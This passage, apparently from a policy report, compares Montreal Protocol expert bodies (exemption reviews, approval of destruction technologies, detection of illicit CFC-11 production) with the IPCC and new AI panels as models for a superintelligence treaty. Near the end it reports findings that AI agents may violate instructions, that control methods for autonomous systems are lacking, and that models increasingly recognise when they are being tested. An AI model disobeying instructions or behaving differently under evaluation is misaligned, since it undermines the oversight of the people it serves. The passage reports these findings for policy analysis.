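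National rules have done more than the treaty to reduce quarantine use of methyl bromide. New Zealand cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024. Exporters stripped the bark from logs or switched to phosphine, another fumigant, and stricter limits on workers' exposure pushed ports to capture methyl bromide after use. Some of the reduction only moved fumigation offshore, under negotiated arrangements to treat logs in the ship's hold when they arrive in India.

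The committee regards several alternatives as at least as effective as methyl bromide for pre-shipment treatment, and has suggested that the Parties consider limiting the exemption to quarantine. Supply may tighten before the Parties act, because the only American company still making methyl bromide has announced that it will stop at the end of 2026.

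## Approved destruction technologies: certifying a process against measured limits

In the exemption cases, governments argued over whether patients, engineers or farmers needed a banned chemical. The Parties also decide which technologies destroy such chemicals well enough to count under the treaty, and experts can answer most of that question with measurements.

### Why the Protocol keeps a list

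The treaty defines a country's production as the amount it makes, minus the amount it uses up in manufacturing other chemicals and the amount it destroys with technologies "approved by the Parties". A country that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical and destroys 10 tonnes in an approved furnace therefore counts 90 tonnes as production. According to UNEP's May 2026 report, it may also make almost as much new chemical as it has destroyed, within the same year and the same group of substances. Countries have seldom used that option. Without an approved list, a government could claim credit for destroying chemicals that had mostly escaped into the air.

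Destroying a chemical does not in itself require the Parties' approval. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/9*, the Parties recalled that the treaty did not oblige them to destroy ozone-depleting substances. Six countries reported destroying 938 tonnes of methyl bromide in total between 1996 and 2016, when the list of approved technologies included none for that chemical.

The exception is HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product of making HCFC-22. Since 2020, countries bound by the Kigali Amendment have had to destroy these factories' HFC-23 emissions as far as practicable, using only approved technologies. The list therefore determines what equipment a factory may lawfully use to destroy HFC-23.

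In *Decision IV/11* (1992), the Parties approved the first technologies and told governments to report each year how much they had destroyed, adjusted for the efficiency of the plant. A country that treats 10 tonnes in a plant with 99.99% efficiency can deduct 9.999 tonnes.

### The measured limits

The main measure is destruction and removal efficiency (DRE). Engineers compare the mass of a chemical that enters the equipment over a set period with the mass that leaves in the exhaust gas:

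DRE = (mass fed in − mass in exhaust) ÷ mass fed in × 100%

Destroying these chemicals can also produce acids, soot, carbon monoxide, and two families of toxic compounds, dioxins and furans. A task force of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) set limits for all of these in 2002. *Decision XXIX/4 TEAP Task Force Report on Destruction Technologies for Controlled Substances* (2018) gives the limits in the table. Concentrated sources are bulk chemicals, and dilute sources are chemicals trapped in a solid such as insulating foam.

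| Measure | Concentrated sources | Dilute sources |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum DRE | 99.99% | 95% |
| Dioxins and furans (toxic equivalent) | 0.2 ng/m³ | 0.5 ng/m³ |
| Hydrogen chloride and chlorine | 100 mg/m³ | 100 mg/m³ |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 5 mg/m³ | 5 mg/m³ |
| Hydrogen bromide and bromine | 5 mg/m³ | 5 mg/m³ |
| Particulates | 50 mg/m³ | 50 mg/m³ |
| Carbon monoxide | 100 mg/m³ | 100 mg/m³ |
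| Demonstrated capacity | 1 kg per hour | 1 kg per hour |

The pollutant limits apply to dry exhaust gas at a standard temperature, pressure and oxygen content, so an operator cannot pass by diluting the exhaust with air. The capacity must come from at least a pilot or demonstration plant.

Some of these numbers reflect what was feasible or what governments already required. The task force chose 95% for foams because it estimated that operators could recover about that share of the chemical from the foam before destroying it. Its dioxin limit for concentrated sources lay between the stricter and looser national rules of the time. In 2011 another task force found that a dioxin limit of 0.1 nanograms would be closer to the industry norm but warned that some approved technologies might fail it, and the Parties left the limit at 0.2.

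The limits also differ in legal weight. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/6*, adopted in 2018, the Parties noted that DRE is the criterion they consider when approving a technology. They suggested that governments use TEAP's advice on other pollutants when writing their own regulations. A technology can therefore gain approval even if TEAP has concerns about its other emissions.

DRE can also be misleading, because the traditional formula counts only the original chemical. TEAP's task force cited a measurement in which a plasma process achieved a DRE of 99.9998% for CFC-12 while turning 25% of it into CFC-13, another controlled substance. TEAP now recommends measuring and accounting for any controlled substances that a process creates.

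### From submission to approval

A government sends performance data to the Ozone Secretariat, TEAP evaluates the data and makes a recommendation, and the Parties decide at their yearly meeting. When Canada submitted a technology for review in 2026, three members of the medical and chemicals committee independently examined the confidential file. The committee questioned Canada, and the reviewers revised their evaluations based on its answers. Two more experts then commented before the committee agreed on its recommendation.

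TEAP does not run its own tests. The 2018 task force assumed in good faith that the data it received came from real measurements, though some of the data came from companies selling the equipment. The exemption reviews have the same weakness, but another laboratory can repeat an exhaust measurement more easily than an outsider can check a grower's claim about local soil.

The Parties approve types of technology, not individual plants. A note in *Annex VII Destruction Technologies Referred to in Article 22(1)* (2017), part of the EU ozone law retained in UK law, explains that the DRE criterion describes what a technology can do and does not always reflect a plant's daily performance, which national standards have to control.

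Engineers in Colombia tested a small rotary kiln that could burn about a tonne of waste an hour, but it could take only 3 to 5 kilograms of CFCs an hour and stay within the acid limits. The Parties have a code of good practice for operators, but they acknowledged in 2018 that it does not provide a framework for comprehensive verification.

### The 2018 review

When the Kigali Amendment brought HFCs under the treaty, the Parties had not approved any technology for destroying them. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIX/4*, adopted in 2017, they asked TEAP to check whether the listed technologies would work on HFCs and to review any others. TEAP set up a task force of 13 experts, who assessed the 16 listed technologies and looked at 11 other processes. They did not consider cost.

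HFC-23 withstands heat better than any other HFC, so the experts treated a technology's success in destroying it as evidence that the technology would work on the others. They did not accept success with another HFC as evidence that a technology would destroy HFC-23.

In April 2018 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel published the task force's first results. It recommended two of the 16 listed technologies for approval, one of them for HFCs other than HFC-23. It rated 11 as "high potential", meaning they looked promising but had not yet been shown to meet all the limits for HFCs. It could not assess the other three.

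Gaseous/fume oxidation, which burns waste gas in a chamber heated by a fuel such as natural gas, had the best evidence. A South Korean plant had destroyed 123 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2010 with a measured DRE of 99.9995%. At that rate, about 0.6 kilograms would have escaped, compared with 12.3 kilograms at the minimum standard. The task force recommended the technology for all HFCs, and the Parties approved it later that year.

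Steam plasma arc, which breaks chemicals apart in electrically heated steam, had an even higher reported DRE, over 99.9999% for CFC-12. One of TEAP's committees had reported in its 2014 assessment that the technology met the criteria. But the task force could not reach the technology's owner to verify that assessment. It classed steam plasma arc as "unable to assess", and the Parties did not add it to the list.

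The task force did not accept governments' claims without evidence either. The United States stated that a method called catalytic destruction had been shown to meet the criteria, but the task force had no performance data to support this. The only efficiency figure it could cite was a 2011 claim of 99.9%, which would let ten times as much chemical escape as the standard for concentrated sources allows. In 2003, the methyl bromide committee had been more trusting with the requests it "noted".

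Measurement still left some room for judgement. At a Chinese plant using nitrogen plasma, instruments found no HFC-23 in the exhaust, which would imply a DRE of 100%. The carbon-credit scheme that paid for the project required the cautious assumption that the gas was present at the lowest concentration the instruments could detect. This gave DREs of 99.988% and 99.984% for two monitoring periods, just below the threshold. If the true concentration was half the detection limit, the actual DRE was above the threshold in both periods.

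The task force received more data during the year and revised some of its ratings. The Parties then approved 12 technologies for concentrated HFCs other than HFC-23, and eight for HFC-23. They approved cement kilns for the first group but not for HFC-23, and asked for more information. A Mexican kiln had handled HFC-23 at 50 kilograms an hour, but Mexico had not given the task force a DRE figure for its April report. The status of cement kilns for HFC-23 was still "not determined" in July 2026.

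The Parties were less strict about missing data on pollutants. According to UNEP's summary of a presentation, a co-chair of the task force told them that it did not recommend approving a process that breaks down methyl bromide with heat. Nobody had supplied measurements of brominated dioxins, toxic by-products that could form at the temperatures the process used. The Parties approved it anyway, consistent with their view that DRE is the criterion for approval.

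### Changes to the list since 2018

In 2023 the Parties approved cement kilns for destroying dilute sources. They also removed the separate entry for portable plasma arc because it was a form of nitrogen plasma arc, which they had already approved (the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/5*).

TEAP assessed steam plasma arc again in 2026, when Canada supplied the missing evidence. For CFC-11, CFC-12, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, the amount that escaped destruction was at most a tenth of what the standard allows. Other emissions were below the advisory limits, and the equipment processed 30 to 50 kilograms an hour. TEAP recommended approval for the main CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs other than HFC-23. Canada stated that the technology had been tested on more than 60 compounds, including some containing bromine, but provided no data on the bromine compounds, so TEAP made no recommendation for halons or methyl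 bromide.

Canada then proposed approving exactly the groups TEAP had recommended, in UNEP's *Draft decision on destruction technologies for controlled substances* (2026). Governments forwarded the draft to the November 2026 Meeting of the Parties for adoption, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

An apparently effective technology had waited eight years, largely because nobody had given the reviewers adequate data. The delay probably did little harm, since countries could use more than a dozen other approved technologies. It would have been harder to defend if steam plasma arc had been the only way to destroy these chemicals.

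The Parties can also narrow an approval. Their early decisions approved technologies for all types of ozone-depleting substance. In 2003, after TEAP's task force had examined performance chemical by chemical, the Parties stopped approving two of those technologies for halons.

### Certifying performance and judging need

Necessity and the lack of alternatives are central to an essential-use request but do not matter when approving a destruction technology. The Parties can approve a furnace for which there is no demand, and TEAP would not recommend one that a country badly needs if its DRE for concentrated chemicals was only 99.9%. An older furnace that still meets the standard also remains eligible after a better one appears, whereas better inhalers weakened the case for exempting CFC inhalers.

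Applicants for inhaler CFCs did not have to show that their use was harmless, but the sponsor of a destruction technology has to show that almost none of the chemical will escape. The second requirement is closer to a safety certificate, and to the scientific consensus on safety that the FLI statement calls for.

The certificate is still narrow. TEAP states that it does not endorse the technologies it reviews as safe for workers or environmentally acceptable. An approval has no expiry date or tonnage limit, so it relies on national regulators to notice when a plant performs badly.

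The reviews have probably also been calmer than those for methyl bromide because less depends on them. Most countries need not destroy old chemicals and rarely use the production credit, so a company whose technology fails review may lose some business, but no industry has to shut down. The record shows that experts can apply a measured standard consistently, but it is little evidence of how well they would do so under heavy commercial pressure.

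### Why the experts could answer the question

The task force was dealing with a known hazard, since scientists already understood what CFCs and HFCs do in the atmosphere and could estimate the damage from each kilogram that escaped. It also had to consider a less familiar danger, that HFCs might form fluorinated dioxins. It found a published study showing that these were much harder to form than chlorinated dioxins, and concluded that it did not need an extra criterion for them.

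Engineers can also repeat the tests as often as they like, feeding a known amount of HFC-23 into a furnace at a chosen temperature and measuring the exhaust. Because chemists understand heat resistance, they can apply the results to chemicals they have not tested. US regulators use the same principle for hazardous-waste incinerators. Once an operator shows that an incinerator can destroy a compound that is hard to break down, regulators assume that it can also destroy compounds ranked as easier.

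The Parties and their experts had agreed on the measure and the threshold before these applications arrived. Governments could still argue about whether 99.99% was strict enough, but they did not have to do so for every furnace. The methyl bromide committee had no such threshold for deciding when an alternative was too expensive.

The trials carried little risk, which may not be true of trials of superintelligence. A pilot plant running at the minimum rate of one kilogram an hour could release at most about a kilogram of the chemical each hour, even if it destroyed none of it, and its operators could shut it down. Engineers could therefore find out how a process failed before anyone used it on a large scale.

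## The CFC-11 emissions of 2012–2019: detecting a breach

Atmospheric scientists can measure what the whole planet emits, much as engineers test a furnace by measuring its exhaust. In 2018 one group used this method to show that somebody was probably still making CFC-11, years after the treaty's final 2010 deadline for ending production.

Manufacturers had used CFC-11 mostly to blow foam. It still supplied about a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere. The Protocol relies on governments to report their own production and has no inspectors to check the figures. According to those reports, production had been close to zero since 2006.

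### Working out emissions from the air

Nobody can meter every old refrigerator and foam panel, so scientists calculate global emissions from changes in the amount already in the air:

emissions = amount destroyed in a year + change in the atmosphere's total

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, assumed that CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years in the atmosphere on average. Without new emissions, its concentration would therefore fall by about 1.7% a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.85% a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what sunlight destroyed. The atmosphere held roughly 6 million tonnes at the time, which implies emissions of a little over 50,000 tonnes a year. The team's fuller calculation gave 54,000, plus or minus 3,000.

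From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration fell by only 0.4% a year. The team estimated average emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25%. The increase was more than twenty times the amount of CFCs the Parties had authorised for inhalers in 2013.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a steady rate. The gas is destroyed in the stratosphere, and changing winds can alter how quickly it gets there and how soon CFC-depleted air comes back down. Montzka and colleagues therefore simulated the period in two three-dimensional models, using recorded weather. Winds explained part of the slowdown, and the true increase in emissions could have been as little as half the first estimate. But when the team held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one.

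Two other measurements also suggested new emissions. Most CFC-11 emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and the gas takes months to spread south, so a new northern source widens the difference in concentration between the hemispheres. That difference had grown by 50%. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with industrial pollutants such as HCFC-22, which it had not done before 2012. The team traced the polluted air to eastern Asia.

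New production was still not the only possible explanation. Old foam contained most of the 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 left in products and equipment in 2008, and it leaks. For those leaks to explain the measurements, the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolishing old buildings might have released more gas, but that should have happened first in rich countries, and American emissions were falling. Factories can also make some CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, though probably not much. The team concluded that the evidence "suggests unreported new production". Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist who did not take part in the study, called it "rogue production" in an interview with the Associated Press (2018).

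### Tracing the source to eastern China

Remote stations such as Mauna Loa mostly sample air that has mixed over thousands of kilometres. To locate a source, scientists need frequent measurements from stations close enough to catch pollution plumes before they disperse. Two such stations were downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma.

Rigby, Park and colleagues used the records from both stations in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). CFC-11 spiked whenever polluted air passed over, and after 2012 the spikes grew. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, and looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched the measurements. They report in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that eastern China emitted around 7,000 tonnes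 a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them.

Eastern China accounted for about 40 to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The share is uncertain because the regional and global increases are both uncertain. Eastern China's increase of 7,000 tonnes is just over half of the first global estimate of 13,000 tonnes. If winds had inflated the global figure by as much as the models allowed, eastern China could account for the whole increase.

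Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded signals consistent with falling regional emissions. Much of the rest of the world, including most of Africa and South America, had no station able to detect a new source, so the researchers could rule out a large increase only in some places. They also could not identify the factories, or even the industry, responsible.

### The response

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (a campaign group) and The New York Times reported that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11. The investigators could name companies, which was impossible from the atmospheric data, but they could not estimate how much gas the whole industry was releasing.

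In November 2018 the Parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel to report on the emissions, and TEAP to report on what kinds of production and use could have caused them. TEAP's task force reported in 2019 that leaks from old products were unlikely to explain the increase. It considered new production for closed-cell insulation foam the most likely cause. Small plants with simple equipment could make CFC-11 pure enough for this foam, which helps explain how producers could have avoided notice.

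Eleven scientists wrote the other panel's report, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). They included Montzka, Rigby and Sunyoung Park, who had all worked on the original discoveries. The Parties thus got advice from the people who knew the measurements best, but the report was a less independent check than one by outsiders would have been. Some overlap was hard to avoid because few scientists have the expertise to do this work.

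Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production sites, as the researchers acknowledged in an article for The Conversation (2019). Emissions then fell quickly. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals*, Park and colleagues (2021) found that eastern China emitted less CFC-11 in 2019 than before the increase began. In a companion paper, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

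| Region | Period | Estimated emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2002–2012 | 54,000 ± 3,000 |
| World | 2014–2016 | 67,000 ± 3,000 |
| World | 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 |
| Eastern China | 2008–2012 | about 7,000 |
| Eastern China | 2014–2017 | about 14,000 |
| Eastern China | 2019 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The timing makes it doubtful that the 2018 paper caused the whole of this fall. Park and colleagues also tracked carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12, which factories often make alongside it. Emissions of both in eastern China began to fall one or two years before those of CFC-11. Production may therefore have started to decline around 2017, before the paper came out. Exposure and enforcement probably helped to complete the decline.

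After the factories closed, CFC-11 remained sealed in the new foam. The second Montzka team estimated that unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the amount held in products by the start of 2020, and most of this will leak out over the coming decades. The range is wide because scientists can measure only the gas that escapes, and must estimate how much was secretly produced using assumptions about how the gas was used.

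### Why measurement worked, and why it took years

The researchers found the breach without China's cooperation, using stations in the United States, South Korea and Japan. A government that submits a false or incomplete production figure still cannot stop the gas from drifting over its neighbours. None of the production had appeared in national reports. Chinese officials may not have lied, because small illegal producers also have reason to hide from their own government.

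The Protocol's institutions deserve only part of the credit for detecting the breach. Scientists at NOAA, which runs its own measurement network, discovered the emissions, and the panels became involved after the scientists published their findings. The treaty had no monitoring network of its own and depended on research that a few national governments chose to fund.

Detection was also slow. Emissions rose after 2012, Montzka and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2017, and the location of the main source became public only in May 2019. Much of the delay was due to natural variation, since scientists need several years of data to distinguish a new source from unusual winds.

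An earlier warning had been ambiguous. Scientists had expected the decline in CFC-11 to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002, as production ended and the gas in old foam ran out. It did not, and for a decade nobody could tell whether the cause was a hidden source or a mistake in the assumptions about leaks and atmospheric lifetimes. Forecasts based on uncertain inventories are a poor way to detect a breach, because analysts can attribute any discrepancy to errors in the inventory.

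If the increase in CFC-11 emissions lasted from 2013 to 2018, it added roughly 40,000 to 80,000 tonnes, depending on how much winds contributed to the slower decline in the gas's atmospheric concentration. The extra emissions slowed the fall in chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about a fifth. The breach was discovered late, but there was still time to respond. A secret AI project would leave no comparable gas to measure and might leave less time.

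### Monitoring gaps in 2026

In its last full assessment, the Scientific Assessment Panel could not determine whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped, because the uncertainties about leaks from old products and the gaps in the observing network were too large (World Meteorological Organization, *Executive Summary. Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2022). The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

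More recent evidence on a related chemical, CFC-12, is reassuring. Estimates of China's CFC-12 emissions based on atmospheric measurements had been lacking for the years after 2020. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026) reports that the emissions kept falling.

Governments have been trying to fill the geographical gaps. They decided in 2024 to evaluate possible sites for new stations and extended the search in 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026) reports that TEAP also included money for regional monitoring in its estimates of what developing countries would need from the Multilateral Fund in 2027–2029.

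At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, however, the Parties adopted no decision on the stations. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they discussed governance, funding, data sharing and liability, but could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries. Some reluctance is understandable, since a host might collect evidence of a breach by a neighbour or by its own industry. Seven years after Rigby and colleagues pointed out the shortage of stations, a new source in much of the global South could still be hard to locate.

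The existing monitoring network may also be getting weaker. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). WMO (2026) also found that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. This recovery may make monitoring harder to fund, even though the CFC-11 emissions began when most governments thought CFC production was over.

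Better measurements would also help with emissions that break no rule. The treaty's limits exclude feedstocks, which are chemicals used up in making other chemicals. Governments accepted this because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these emissions are now holding back the ozone layer's recovery.

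Emissions of the by-product HFC-23 calculated from atmospheric measurements are also higher than the total that governments report. In Kigali the Parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis and encouraged governments to share their measurements, but did not require it.

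## The ozone panels and the IPCC compared

### What the six ozone cases share

In each of the six ozone cases, the treaty's limits applied unless the Parties changed them. An inhaler company could not legally obtain newly made CFCs without an exemption, and a government could not subtract destroyed chemicals from its production figure unless they were destroyed with an approved technology. Anyone who wanted looser rules had to persuade a meeting of governments, and if the governments could not agree, the limits stayed as they were.

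The Parties also asked narrow questions. In 2013 they wanted TEAP to tell them how many tonnes of CFCs Russia's inhaler makers needed for the following year, not whether CFCs were dangerous. TEAP published its answer before the yearly meeting, and the Parties recorded their response in a numbered decision. An outsider can compare the two and see where governments departed from the advice.

| Case | Question for the experts | How the Parties used the answer |
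|---|---|---|
| Phase-out dates | How soon can users manage without the chemical? | Set dates near the limit of what the panels thought feasible, and sometimes beyond it |
| Inhalers | How much CFC do patients still need? | Usually granted the recommended amount |
| Halons and rocket solvent | Do users have substitutes or old stock? | Refused halons as advised; permitted the solvent in shrinking amounts |
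| Methyl bromide | Do growers have a feasible alternative? | Bargained over the total and the conditions |
| Destruction technologies | Does the process destroy enough of the chemical? | Approved most technologies as advised, and one against advice |
| CFC-11 emissions | What is causing them? | Began evaluating sites for monitoring stations, but could not agree on the arrangements in 2026 |

The CFC-11 case fits the pattern least well, because scientists had found the emissions before the Parties asked about them.

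The experts judged need in the exemption cases and performance in the destruction reviews. Governments mostly deferred to them but bargained over methyl bromide, where the committee had no agreed threshold and American growers had a great deal to lose. The destruction reviews had a clear threshold and little money at stake, so comparing them with the methyl bromide case doesn't show whether the threshold or the money mattered more.

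### How the IPCC works

Every member state of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part in the IPCC, and governments make its major decisions together. Under the IPCC's (1998) governing principles, its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", although they can cover facts that bear on a particular policy.

Governments also endorse the finished reports. They discuss and approve each summary for policymakers line by line (IPCC, 2024). The scientists who drafted it take part to ensure that every change is consistent with the full report. Governments accept the full report without going through its wording. If they cannot reach consensus on a text, the IPCC's principles require them to explain their differing views.

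Line-by-line approval gives the summaries unusual authority, because a government cannot easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegates approved. *The Politics of Approval* describes how these sentences later appear in ministers' speeches and shape climate negotiations.

But governments also use the approval session to protect their interests. In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary that closed the IPCC's sixth assessment. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary's message. IISD gave a milder account, in which no single delegation dominated. It also reported that the session ended 49 hours late, which raised concerns about who had been able to take part.

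TEAP's reports reach governments unedited, so a government that dislikes the advice can argue against following it but cannot rewrite it. The IPCC gives governments more control over the text of its reports, even though it is further from binding decisions than TEAP is.

The IPCC also works much more slowly than TEAP. It publishes its main reports every five to seven years, according to AFP's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026). The current cycle began in July 2023 and should end with a synthesis report in 2029, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. TEAP advises on a nomination within three months of the January deadline, and the Parties usually decide by the end of the year.

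Governments have not even agreed when the three main reports of the current cycle should appear. Supporters of a fast timetable want all three to feed into the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, which next concludes in 2028. Saudi Arabia and India asked to delay publication until 2029, after a crucial UN climate conference in 2028. The case for waiting has some merit. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so finishing in 2028 would give them less time than in any previous cycle.

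By October 2026 governments had narrowed the choice to four timetables. Under all four, only the report on physical science would be ready before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. That month's meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again.

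Even when a report arrives on time, climate negotiators have no duty to act on it. The Paris Agreement's stocktake comes closest to imposing one, because its outcome "shall inform" countries when they update their climate plans, but each country still decides what to promise.

### The 1.5 °C report

The IPCC came closest to answering a commissioned question with its 2018 special report on global warming of 1.5 °C. In December 2015, governments in Paris agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. In the same decision, they invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and on the emission pathways that would lead to it.

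This request had a subject and a deadline, much like a question to TEAP. But governments had already adopted the temperature goal, and they did not commit to any decision after receiving the answer.

The scientists met the deadline. They found that people had already warmed the planet by about 1 °C, and that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5 °C, and by more than 99% at 2 °C. To stay at 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Governments' pledges under the Paris Agreement were not enough to meet this goal.

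Governments approved the summary in Songdo, South Korea, in October 2018, after a week of negotiation. Bose and Raman (2018), in *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*, describe a long argument over how to present gaps in knowledge and a dispute over how to reflect equity.

Governments had requested the report and approved its summary line by line. Two months later, at the COP24 climate talks in Katowice, Poland, most of them wanted to "welcome" it, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The conference works by consensus, so four countries could block the word. The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" rather than its contents, and invited countries to use the information in it.

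The report still influenced governments. In Glasgow in 2021, they recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 °C required a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, which was the IPCC's figure. But they did not divide the cut among countries, so no government could be in breach of it. By contrast, when TEAP advised against halon exemptions in 1993, the Parties refused every request within months.

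### Should assessment be separate from decisions?

Defenders of the IPCC's distance from decisions can point to three advantages. Lobbyists have less reason to target scientists who do not decide anyone's permit. California's strawberry growers went to Montreal in 2004 to challenge TEAP's advice because it would affect how much methyl bromide they could use. Distance also makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to take part, since accepting a finding does not commit them to cutting emissions. Governments also have less reason to dispute the science in a report that has no automatic consequences.

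Some evidence supports this view. *Analysing the IPCC as actors, activities and forms of authority* reviews research suggesting that such bodies succeed only if their participants can maintain a boundary between science and policy. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers joined in approving the 2018 summary, even though the emission cuts it described would sharply reduce demand for their main export. They might not have done so if approval had triggered binding limits.

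The third advantage looks weaker in practice. Governments have fought over the wording of IPCC summaries, the dates of its reports and which verb to use when receiving one of them, although none of these was binding. Governments seem to contest a report when they expect it to influence people, whether or not it has legal force.

The main argument for linking assessment to a decision is that it changes who benefits from delay. Under the ozone rules, an applicant without an exemption has to stop, so it has a reason to supply evidence and wants the experts to report on time. In the climate talks, a government that expects unwelcome findings can gain by postponing them, because emissions continue in the meantime. A ban on superintelligence would give developers the same incentive as the ozone applicants, but it would also give governments that favoured the ban a reason to delay the panel.

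Linking expert advice to a specific decision also forces experts to give answers that governments can act on. Even when more research is needed, TEAP has to make a recommendation or state that it cannot. The Parties then have to grant the exemption or leave the ban in place, whereas climate negotiators can receive an IPCC report without making a decision.

The link does not explain all of the ozone treaty's success, because replacing CFCs was a far smaller task than giving up fossil fuels, which supply most of the world's energy. Governments might have resisted a climate panel with TEAP's powers so strongly that they never created it. The ozone treaty's own meetings became more like the IPCC's when the economic stakes rose over methyl bromide, a fumigant used by strawberry growers, with missed agreements, extra sessions and complaints about the experts' standards. Far more would be at stake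 with superintelligence than with methyl bromide.

The Montreal Protocol also shows that governments can use more than one design. Its Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the atmosphere, while TEAP handles individual requests. A treaty on superintelligence could have one body assess whether anyone knows how to control such a system and another examine a particular developer's plans. The first would be much like the IPCC, but smaller and faster.

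### The AI bodies that already exist

Two bodies already do something close to the first job. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to publish an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel can also issue shorter briefs on particular topics.

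The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or employer. They must disclose conflicts of interest before appointment and throughout their term. Unlike TEAP's rules, the resolution provides no way to recuse a member whose interests bear on a particular finding.

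This gap has already caused a dispute. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), Ukraine objected that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together. Britain urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and to publish it.

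The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. Governments did not edit the report. It found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that act on their own to achieve goals, will not violate instructions. It also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that leading models are increasingly able to recognise when someone is testing them. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

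These findings bear directly on the FLI statement's demand for scientific consensus on safety. The panel uses the phrase "broad consensus" to describe its members' agreement with the report, but adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. That rule is sensible for a survey of a whole field but would work poorly for deciding whether to lift a ban, because several members could reject the one finding the decision depended on and still support the report in general. A panel with that job would need to record each member's view on the specific question.

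The report has almost no link to decisions. The panel presents it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss AI and the chairs write a summary. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will be in New York, in May 2027 according to Fudan University (2026). The chairs of the second meeting must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of an earlier UN agreement on digital policy. Governments have no ban to relax and no applications to judge in this process.

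Governments could strengthen the tie without creating a new body, since the panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from them. They could ask it every year whether the evidence shows that a superintelligent system can be controlled. But the General Assembly has limited the panel to non-military AI, so a military superintelligence project would fall outside its mandate unless governments changed it.

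The other body produces the International AI Safety Report, which the British government set up after hosting a summit on AI safety in 2023. More than 70 experts contributed to the interim edition, including 32 nominated by governments and international organisations. Bengio, who chairs the project, explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that it made no policy recommendations because its sponsors had asked for none. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists 100 experts and nominees from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. Another edition followed in 2026.

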